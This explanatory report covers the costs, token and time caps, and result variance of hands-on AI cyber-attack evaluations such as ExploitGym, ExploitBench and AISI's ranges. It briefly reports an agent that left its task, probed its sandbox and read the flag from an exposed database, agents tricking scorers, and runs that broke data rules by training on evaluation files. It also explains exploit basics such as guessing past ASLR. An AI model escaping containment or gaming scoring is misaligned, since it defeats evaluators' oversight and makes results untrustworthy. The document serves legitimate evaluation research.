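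A low cost per success doesn't mean a model is good at hacking. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded less than half as often as Opus 4.6 but cost a third as much per success. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, which saves money whether or not the decision is right. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is undefined.

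An average over a mixed set of tasks can also mislead. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym attempts cost $23 on average, but its overall cost per success was $259 because about 91% of the money went on tasks it failed. An attacker who could identify easy targets in advance would pay much less than $259 per success, while one who needed to exploit a particular hard target might spend any amount without succeeding.

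### Machines

Renting computers for the targets adds little to the bill when the model is expensive. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues used large servers, including cloud machines with 96 virtual processors, and gave each agent four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. GPT-5.5 averaged 70 minutes per task, so a pass needed about 1,045 hours of agent time. If each server costs $5 an hour and runs 12 agents, which leaves half its processors for the targets, the pass would take 87 server-hours and cost about $435, or 1.4% of the $31,000 model bill.

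Machine time makes up a larger share of the cost when the model is cheap or the test needs special hardware. *InferenceBench* (2026), which has agents speed up the software that runs language models, puts the cost of a 12-run evaluation at roughly $70 to $1,650, depending on the model. Graphics processors for those runs cost about $48. *InferenceBench* isn't a security test, but the same reasoning applies to security tests because the cost of machine time stays nearly constant while the model's price varies.

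Cyber ranges are more expensive to host because a whole network must keep running throughout the test. If we assume 20 machines at 20 cents per machine-hour, hosting the median 15.4-hour run on AISI's Zero Energy would add about $62 to the $168 of model time.

Storage is another expense. Each of ExploitBench's 41 containers takes up about 80 GB before compression, because it includes nine compiled versions of V8 along with the source code. Keeping full copies of all of them takes more than 3 terabytes on every server that runs the test.

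Running these tests quickly takes engineering work as well as money. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that running their agent tests one after another could take weeks, so they wrote software to spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours. This takes about the same number of machine-hours, but somebody has to write and maintain the software. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that the model companies' request limits, rather than their own system, determined how many attempts could run at once.

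### Building tasks and keeping them working

Zhang, Ji and colleagues call the work behind each task in BountyBench "highly labor-intensive". This benchmark turns 40 real bug reports from 25 open-source systems into tasks. For each one, the team followed these steps:

1. Install the system with its servers and databases, and fill the databases with data.
2. Reproduce the flaw by hand from the bug report and write a working exploit.
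3. Check that the exploit also works automatically in the agent's environment.
4. Check the official fix, or write one if none exists, and confirm that it stops the exploit.
5. Add tests that the system still works properly, and track down any that pass on one run and fail on the next.

Team members also reviewed each other's code at every step and read the agents' runs. They don't report how many hours this took. If a task took two days at an assumed $500 a day, it would cost $1,000, about 20 times as much as an expert-written WMDP question ($48).

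Some of the work produces no task. While building ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate flaws in V8 and kept 185 after trying to reproduce them. They also had to recompile the ordinary programs because the original versions shut down at the first memory error, before any attack could develop.

Scoring needs its own software. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 steps towards a full exploit and checks each one without a judge model. To do that, Lee and Brumley wrote a server program of about 2,600 lines, a 1,000-line extension to V8's test program and a 1,300-line scaffold.

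Building the range takes the longest. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, while 12 runs on it at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model time. Even if only one person had built it, at an assumed $10,000 a month, the work would have cost $50,000, or 25 times as much as the runs. That ratio falls each time AISI tests another model on the same range, though the range stops being useful for comparing models once they solve it too reliably to be told apart.

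Finished tasks also need upkeep, because software libraries change and agents find ways to satisfy a scorer without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the cost of an automated method for making scorers harder to trick. On Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks, running the models cost $153 for 105 tasks, or $1.45 each. That excludes some judging and review calls and all preparation. Using someone else's finished tests takes work too. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they standardised the process, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week.

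### Checking transcripts and containing the agents

A captured flag shows that the agent got in, but finding out how requires reading the transcript. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had people settle the 6% of cases where the two judge models disagreed. They also had two experts hand-label a sample of 59 attempts to test the judges.

ExploitBench uses fixed rules to search the transcripts for signs of cheating. In 615 attempts, the search produced 21 serious and 444 moderate warnings, which Lee and Brumley used to decide where people should look. If each warning took ten minutes to review, one person would need about two working weeks to review all 465. Judge models cost less than people. In *StealthBench*, they added about 18% to the price of each attempt.

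Skipping the check can cost more than doing it. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one customer-service scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. By then they had spent a significant amount on the runs, and they had to exclude that scaffold from their analysis.

An interactive test also gives a capable attacker a computer, so testers have to limit what it can reach. ExploitGym sends all of an agent's internet traffic through a filter that allows software downloads from a short list of sites and blocks everything else. The Linux tasks need a full virtual machine as the target because a container shares its host's kernel. The test starts a new virtual machine for every connection.

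These barriers need testing too. In one of Wiz Research and Irregular's runs, an agent gave up on the website and began exploring its sandbox. It found an open port that led to a database with information about the running agents, read the flag there and submitted it. The testers then had to repair the sandbox. A question set doesn't have this expense, because the model only returns text.

### Compared with a question set

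The table below puts the model costs side by side. "One pass" means one attempt at every task or question.

| Test and model | Items | Cost per item | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set, letter only, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000 | under $0.001 | $1.35 |
| Question set, with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000 | $0.016 | $31 |
| Cybench, GPT-5.5 | 39 | $0.36 | $14 |
| Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | $0.81 | $32 |
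| ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 | 41 | $51 | $2,100 |
| ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | $204 | $8,400 |
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | 898 | $35 | $31,000 |

A pass over a small capture-the-flag suite now costs about as much in model time as answering 2,000 questions with reasoning. The comparison is approximate because the models in the table differ. It also holds only for a small suite, because a single Cybench attempt still costs 20 to 50 times as much as a question. A tester who already has working containers has little reason to choose the question set on price alone.

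The cost gap remains wide for tasks that look more like real attacks. One ExploitGym pass with GPT-5.5 costs about $31,000, or 1,000 times as much as the $31 question set, and three passes would cost $93,000, excluding servers and staff. Unlike a finished question set, an exploit benchmark or a cyber range needs engineers for as long as it is in use, and cheaper tokens won't lower their salaries.

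## How does the spending limit change the result?

On AISI's Zero Energy range, the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes. With a two-hour limit, all 12 would have failed, so a score from a hands-on test means little unless the limit is reported with it. Every hands-on test has such a limit, in tokens, turns, hours or dollars, because an agent that can't find a way in may otherwise keep trying and adding to the cost.

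### Attempts that run out of budget

An attempt ends when the agent succeeds or gives up, or when the test program stops it at the cap. Testers normally count the last two outcomes as failures, but a higher cap could change only the last one. An agent that gave up after 12 million tokens would also have failed with a cap of 50 million, whereas one that the program stopped at 12 million might have found the flag at 13 million, or never.

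Statisticians call the stopped attempt censored. The tester knows that it did not succeed within 12 million tokens, but not whether it would have succeeded with more, or how many more it would have needed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies this idea to language models that answer questions, recording an answer that hits the token cap as unfinished instead of wrong. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies it to agents, counting the interactions an agent needs before it succeeds.

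When a limit cuts off some attempts (censoring), the score without that limit can only be given as a range. In ExploitGym's two-hour test, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the 898 flaws and ran out of time on another 24%, so its score with unlimited time could be anywhere from 17% to about 41%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% and ran out of time on 36%, for a range of 13% to 49%. The upper figures are surely too high, since many of the unfinished attempts would still have failed. But because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from the two-hour results alone which model would do better without a limit.

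*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens to build cheap programs that could do a large job for it, and many agents ran out before they finished. When the researchers let such runs continue, some agents improved substantially and others did not. A bigger budget would not have helped one agent, which mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49 and submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

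### Drawing the curve

A tester who runs every attempt with one high cap can work out the score for any lower cap from the same records. For each successful attempt, McFadyen and colleagues note the token count κ at which it succeeded. With N attempts, the score at a budget of t tokens is:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here s is 1 for an attempt that eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens.

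Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 4, 8 and 30 million tokens. The agent gives up on the fourth after 12 million and is still working on the fifth when it reaches the cap.

| Cap (million tokens) | Successes | Score | Tokens used by all five (million) | Tokens per success (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 24 | 24 |
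| 10 | 2 | 40% | 42 | 21 |
| 30 | 3 | 60% | 84 | 28 |
| 50 | 3 | 60% | 104 | 35 |

The calculation assumes that the agent would behave the same way under a lower limit. An agent that knows it has little budget left may hurry or skip checks. As Cheng and colleagues note, ExploitBench's reminders to wrap up come near the 300-turn limit, so a curve drawn from those runs doesn't show what the agent would have done with a limit of 100 turns.

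All attempts should also have the same cap. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but five up to 100 million. Beyond 10 million, the curve excludes the runs that stopped there, so it is based on a third as many runs.

### AISI's budget studies

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At this rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another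 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues drew the curves for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They used five attempts per task, a cap of 50 million tokens, and a scaffold that compacted long histories. All ten curves were still rising at the cap.

However, "still rising" is a low threshold. It means a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling, which comes to 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, so two additional successes in that range were enough to meet it. The result shows that 50 million tokens had not exhausted what the models could do, but not how much more they could do.

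The newer models solved more of the tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve at least twice in five attempts, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, according to the fitted trend. The gap between old and new models widened as the budget grew because newer models needed fewer tokens for easy tasks and could solve hard ones with large budgets.

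The 8% figure is less certain than the general pattern. It would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, and each task was attempted so few times that one first solved at 20 million tokens might have been solved at 5 million on another try. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of an earlier international testing exercise, found almost no benefit from larger budgets. It simulated different token limits for runs on Cybench and Intercode, another set of security puzzles. Nearly all the successes possible with 5 million tokens came within the first 2.5 million. One model hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet more tokens hardly helped it. This is probably because the models were older. AISI announced the exercise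 in July 2025 and dates the change in how well models use long runs to about November of that year.

### Time horizons

AISI also reports its results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

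To find the horizon, AISI fits a curve to the success rates. In its simplest form, the curve for a task of expert time T is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln T)}} \qquad \text{so the 80\% horizon is } e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$$

The numbers a and b come from the fit. If a larger budget turns failures on long tasks into successes, the curve falls at longer task lengths and the horizon gets longer.

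AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates the time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A low token limit reduces success most on long tasks because they need more tokens. Across AISI's tasks and a set of software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew with expert time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes an expert ten times as long therefore takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. On The Last Ones, no model AISI tested completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

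The 14-hour figure is shaky. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon at all. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours comes from extending the curve past the last data point. (The low-budget estimates for the strongest models have wide error bands too.)

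The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI's trend in horizons by release date, for models from the past year, is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. But AISI's earlier estimate at 2.5 million tokens, which included models going back to late 2024, was 4.7 months, or about 143 days. Restricting the trend to recent models therefore shortened the doubling time by about the same factor as raising the budget did.

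A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that popularised the measure. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of security tasks, a trend that starts from models with horizons of a few minutes exaggerates how fast ability has grown.

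### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens to spend on a task can give them all to one attempt, which is called serial spending, or divide them among ten attempts of 5 million, which is called parallel spending. If each short attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

If an agent makes ten independent short attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% when each has a 20% chance of success, and 40% when each has a 5% chance. If a single long attempt with the same total budget would succeed 60% of the time, dividing the budget is better at 20% but worse at 5%. The choice therefore depends on how much an agent can get done in a short attempt.

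Dividing the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts may achieve very little in a network attack. During an attempt, the agent collects passwords, leaves tools on machines it controls and uses each machine to reach the next. A new attempt starts from a clean copy of the environment, so the agent has to scan the network and break into the first machine again. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million would probably have produced no complete attack. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times out of ten.

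McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of spending on five non-security benchmarks. The table shows the average success rate of six models at the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Keeps state? | One long attempt | Best of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | No | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | No | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Yes | 65.7% | 72.0% |
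| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Yes | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Yes | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Dividing the token budget among several attempts helped on all five benchmarks, but much less on the three where the environment keeps state. Ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 5 million or more on those three. Newer models gained less than older ones from dividing the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for security tasks. TerminalBench is probably the closest of the five to such tasks, because its agents also work through a command line.

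Splitting a token budget into a few sessions may work best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle and found that three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. It also found that once an agent had summarised its history a few times, it improved no faster than it would have by starting afresh and keeping the best result.

### Limits in hours

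ExploitGym limits each attempt to two hours rather than to a set number of tokens. To test the effect of this limit, Wang and colleagues ran two models for up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and almost none after that. Mythos Preview's successes rose steeply for the first hour and were still increasing well past the second. The two-hour limit captured nearly all of the weaker model's successes but missed more of the stronger model's, so it understated the gap between them.

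The size of the shortfall is harder to state. The overlaps that Wang and colleagues report imply that the models together solved 190 different flaws in the two-hour runs. Including the six-hour runs brings the total to 239. Some of the extra 49 may have come from trying again rather than from the longer limit, because each model had only one attempt per flaw in the two-hour test.

A longer limit does not help an agent that gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early, and spent an average of only 14 minutes on each flaw.

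When the limit is set in hours, the score also depends on the speed of the model service and the tools. A busy server can lower a score under a two-hour limit without any change in the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured both time and tokens on mathematics problems. One agent program produced 24.6% fewer tokens than the bare model but took 49.6% longer, so a time limit would favour the bare model and a limit on output tokens would favour the agent program.

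Limits on turns have a similar weakness, because one model may write far more per turn than another. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Both models were limited to 300 turns. With a tight cap on output tokens instead, GPT-5.6 Sol might have scored much higher than Mythos Preview.

### A low cap or a high one?

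AISI deliberately keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, though it says this understates what models can do. Keeping the cap there means that models tested a year apart work under the same conditions and fail often enough for differences between them to show. A low cap also leaves money for more attempts. It fairly represents an attacker with a small budget, which McFadyen and colleagues consider worth measuring in its own right.

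A determined attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, which almost any criminal group could afford. As token prices fall, budgets that look large now will become ordinary. If a government or company is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, a score from a test with a low cap can lead it to underestimate the risk.

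A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as models use tokens more efficiently. If the newest model needs 40% as many tokens for the same task as a model from a year earlier, it can do as much with 2.5 million tokens as the older model could with about 6 million. Some of the progress measured under the cap therefore comes from models using fewer tokens. The cap also hasn't stopped models from reaching the maximum score. By May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the same limit.

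For safety decisions, the case for a high cap is stronger. Scores can still be compared at lower limits, because a curve of score against tokens from long runs includes the score at 2.5 million tokens, as long as the agent doesn't adjust to its limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing models at equal budgets. Of 61 sources they checked, mostly on benchmarks outside security, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

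### Choosing a cap

One way to choose a cap, which AISI suggests, is to look for the point where cost per success is lowest. Cost per success first falls and then rises as the cap goes up, and in the worked example above it is lowest at a cap of 10 million tokens.

That suits a tester who wants many successes to study at the lowest price, but the example agent scores 40% at the 10-million-token cap instead of 60%. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 million uses another 42 million tokens across the five attempts and adds one success. Raising it from 30 to 50 million uses another 20 million and adds none. A tester who wants to find the agent's highest score would choose 30 million in this case, but only after running the attempts to 50 million to see that the score had stopped rising.

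Evaluators can try a few of the hardest tasks with a very high cap before setting the cap for the whole suite. The trial should use the strongest model in the comparison, since a weaker one may level off much sooner. Evaluators can also check what stopped the attempts, because a limit on turns, a timeout or a scaffold that doesn't retain earlier work can make results level off while the agent could still make progress. AISI is working on a more formal rule, a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops reaching new tasks.

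### Can short runs predict long ones?

If the success rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of the token limit, a tester could run short attempts and use them to forecast the results of longer ones. Suppose a model makes 355 attempts and scores 20% with 2.5 million tokens and 25% with 5 million. Reaching 50 million takes another 3.3 doublings, so the forecast is about 42%. But chance could easily move the 5-point step by 2 points in either direction, which would shift the forecast by 7 or 8 points.

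Later results may also depart from the early trend. In ExploitGym's six-hour runs, a forecast from the first half hour would have predicted many later successes for Claude Opus 4.6 that never happened. Stopping early can also lead a tester to underestimate a model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which models had to trigger 18 recently patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview triggered 13 within 40 minutes, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that it had finished, but it triggered a fourteenth after roughly three hours.

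A safer plan is to run every task briefly, then let a random selection of the unfinished attempts continue to a high spending limit. The tester can measure what share of those attempts succeed and apply it to the ones that were stopped. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* develops a more elaborate version, which predicts an upper limit on the interactions each new task will need and corrects for the runs that stopped early. Hacking tasks still have no established method. In July 2026, AISI listed forecasting high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question and said it was developing methods to do so.

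## Why do identical runs of the same agent end differently?

Two attempts with the same model, scaffold, budget and task can end differently, with one capturing the flag and the other failing. In a long run, a small difference in wording can lead the agent to run a different command, whose output affects everything it does next. Some security tasks add another source of chance, because a finished exploit may work on one try and fail on the next.

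### From one token to a different result

Shark, one of the websites that Wiz Research and Irregular built, had a folder named "uploads" that anyone on the internet could open. An experienced human tester would find it quickly. The AI agents wrote their own scripts and lists of folder names to try. In runs where the list lacked "uploads", the agent never found the folder and turned to more sophisticated attacks, such as analysing the site's cryptography.

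Identical runs can end differently because the model picks its tokens partly at random, and even at temperature 0, rounding can change a token. The model reads each new token before picking the next, so one changed token shifts the probabilities of all later ones. Often this doesn't change what the agent does, since two differently worded plans may lead to the same command. But once the commands differ, the target may return different output, and the two runs then continue from different information.

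Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of the same coding agent diverged. The agent, which used the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and completed the task.

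This pair of runs doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. Both agents found the right file, and the first made its mistake later, when it edited the code. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each of the two wordings and compare the success rates.

### Ten passes over the same 500 tasks

The Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check the result. SWE-bench Verified is not a cyber test, but as in hands-on cyber tests, agents work by running commands and reading the output.

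Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on it, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They made ten passes with each of the 12 configurations, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score over the ten passes, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
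| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature, so a team that ran it once could have reported either figure. A new model that beats an old one by two or three points on a single pass may therefore be no better.

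According to the paper's abstract, the standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but that holds for only three of the six configurations. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four configurations and lower in none. Those increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter. The table does show that temperature 0 does not make agents' results repeatable. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

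The runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens. The median split moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points may sound small, but it is an average over 500 tasks, on which good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If attempts are independent and task i succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of one pass over N tasks is:

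$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{w}{N}} \qquad \text{where } w = \text{the average of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here w is the variance between attempts at the same task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, w is 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if every task ended the same way each time, and 0.23 if every task had the same 34.4% chance of success. This agent was about halfway between the two. On a suite of 40 equally unpredictable tasks, the size of Cybench, the standard deviation of the score would be 5.3 points, or about two tasks.

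Both scaffolds kept the full history of each run. Many scaffolds for longer cyber tasks summarise it instead, and a summary might include a password in one run and omit it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of such summaries to future work.

### Hard tasks or an inconsistent agent?

An agent that scores 50% may solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, or it may solve every task half the time. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, distinguish these cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure that medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

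$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

The numerator is the between-task variance, meaning how much the agent's success rate differs from task to task. The denominator is the between-task variance plus the within-task variance. The first agent has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Each model answered every question 64 times. GAIA isn't a cyber test either. Level 1 questions take up to five steps, level 2 questions five to ten, and level 3 questions any number. The last column is calculated from the published ICC and between-task variance.

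| Level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good. On level 3 the ICC doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But the last column shows that GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could solve some hard questions and not others, which raised the between-task variance even more. GPT-4o's results varied less because it nearly always failed.

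The ICC is therefore a poor guide to consistency without the within-task variance, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting both. The ICC also comes out too high when there are few attempts per question, because chance makes the questions look more different than they are. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 questions was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. Some of the variation may come from the scoring rather than the agents, because a model marked the answers and any run longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

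A better model can be less predictable on other tasks too. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74).

### Fifty-two runs of each agent

Averages over many tasks hide how widely results on a single task can vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated one machine-learning task, which involved no hacking, hundreds of times. The agent received a working program that predicts late flights and had to improve it. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

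Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared six pairings, three scaffolds with two models each, over 52 runs per pairing. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Identical runs varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.0107 for the median pairing. When two pairings on the same model were compared by the average of three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of runs.

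Nearly all the variation came from the agents writing different programs rather than from scoring errors, since retraining a delivered program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002. Changes in the hosted model service, which outside users can't hold constant, may have contributed.

The pairings were also close in ability, which makes them hard to rank. Moving the three scaffolds from a small model to a larger one in the same family raised the average by 0.0091. That difference was easy to detect with 52 runs of each pairing, but with a single run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

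Unusually high scores are worth checking for rule violations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The figures above exclude all ten runs.

### Repeated attempts in cyber tests

Repeated cyber runs are fewer, but they too often end differently.

| Test | Agent's model | Outcome |
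|---|---|---|
| Three web challenges | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flag found in 30% to 60% of runs |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 3 of 10 |
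| ExploitBench, 18 flaws fully exploited at least once | Claude Mythos Preview | Median of 2 successes in 3 attempts |

The first row comes from Wiz Research and Irregular, who don't give the number of runs. They count all three challenges as solved because an attacker could try four or five times. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent tries has an 83% chance of finding the flag.

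In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, every attempt had the same budget, and some completed all 32 steps and took over the whole network. The average was 22 steps, so the seven attempts that fell short must have averaged about 18, little more than halfway.

AISI attributes the later rise from 3 to 6 completions to a stronger version of the model. This is plausible because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system range that the first version had failed. The results on The Last Ones alone would be weak evidence, because if both versions had the same 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

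Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench also looks at an intermediate stage, in which the agent gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox. On flaws where at least one attempt reached this stage, about 60% to 80% of attempts did. Leaving out flaws where no attempt reached it makes agents look more reliable than they are. A flaw with a true success rate of 50% would average 57% on this measure.

Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws in the plain version of the test and 16 in the version with reminders. Cheng and colleagues count 21 distinct flaws across both versions, so the model exploited only 13 of them in both. The reminders may have caused some of the difference, but ordinary variation between attempts could also produce it.

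The Cybench results described earlier only set limits on how much runs vary. GPT-4o solved 5 of 40 tasks in a single pass and 7 with the best of three attempts, so at least two tasks ended differently across attempts. GPT-5.5 made three attempts at each of the 39 tasks in the Inspect Evals version and failed about 7 of the 117. The standard deviation of the score from a single pass would be about 3 percentage points if those failures fell on seven different tasks, and about 1 point if they fell on as few tasks as possible.

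### Exploits that work only sometimes

The same exploit may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because its success can depend on where the target's data is in memory and on when other programs run. The finished program in a coding test normally behaves the same way each time.

Many exploits overwrite a pointer, a stored memory address, so that the program jumps to a place the attacker has chosen. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) defends against this by loading a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. An address that worked once will probably crash the program after a restart, so the attacker must either make the program leak a current address or guess one.

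Guessing can work if the attacker replaces only the end of a pointer. Systems usually shift memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, which leaves the last 12 bits of every address unchanged. An attacker who overwrites the last 16 bits therefore has to guess only four bits, and succeeds one time in 16. If the target restarts with a new layout after each crash, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − (15/16)⁵⁰, or 96%. Wang and colleagues saw agents in ExploitGym use partial overwrites and brute-force guesses. The agents could attack the same target repeatedly within an attempt, which would even out much of this luck before scoring.

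The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues give two reasons that involve chance:

- All programs on the machine share the kernel's heap, the memory in which it stores data as it runs. Other programs' activity can therefore move the data an exploit needs.
- Many kernel flaws are race conditions, in which the attack works only if two operations happen in a particular order. The attacker can influence the timing but not fully control it.

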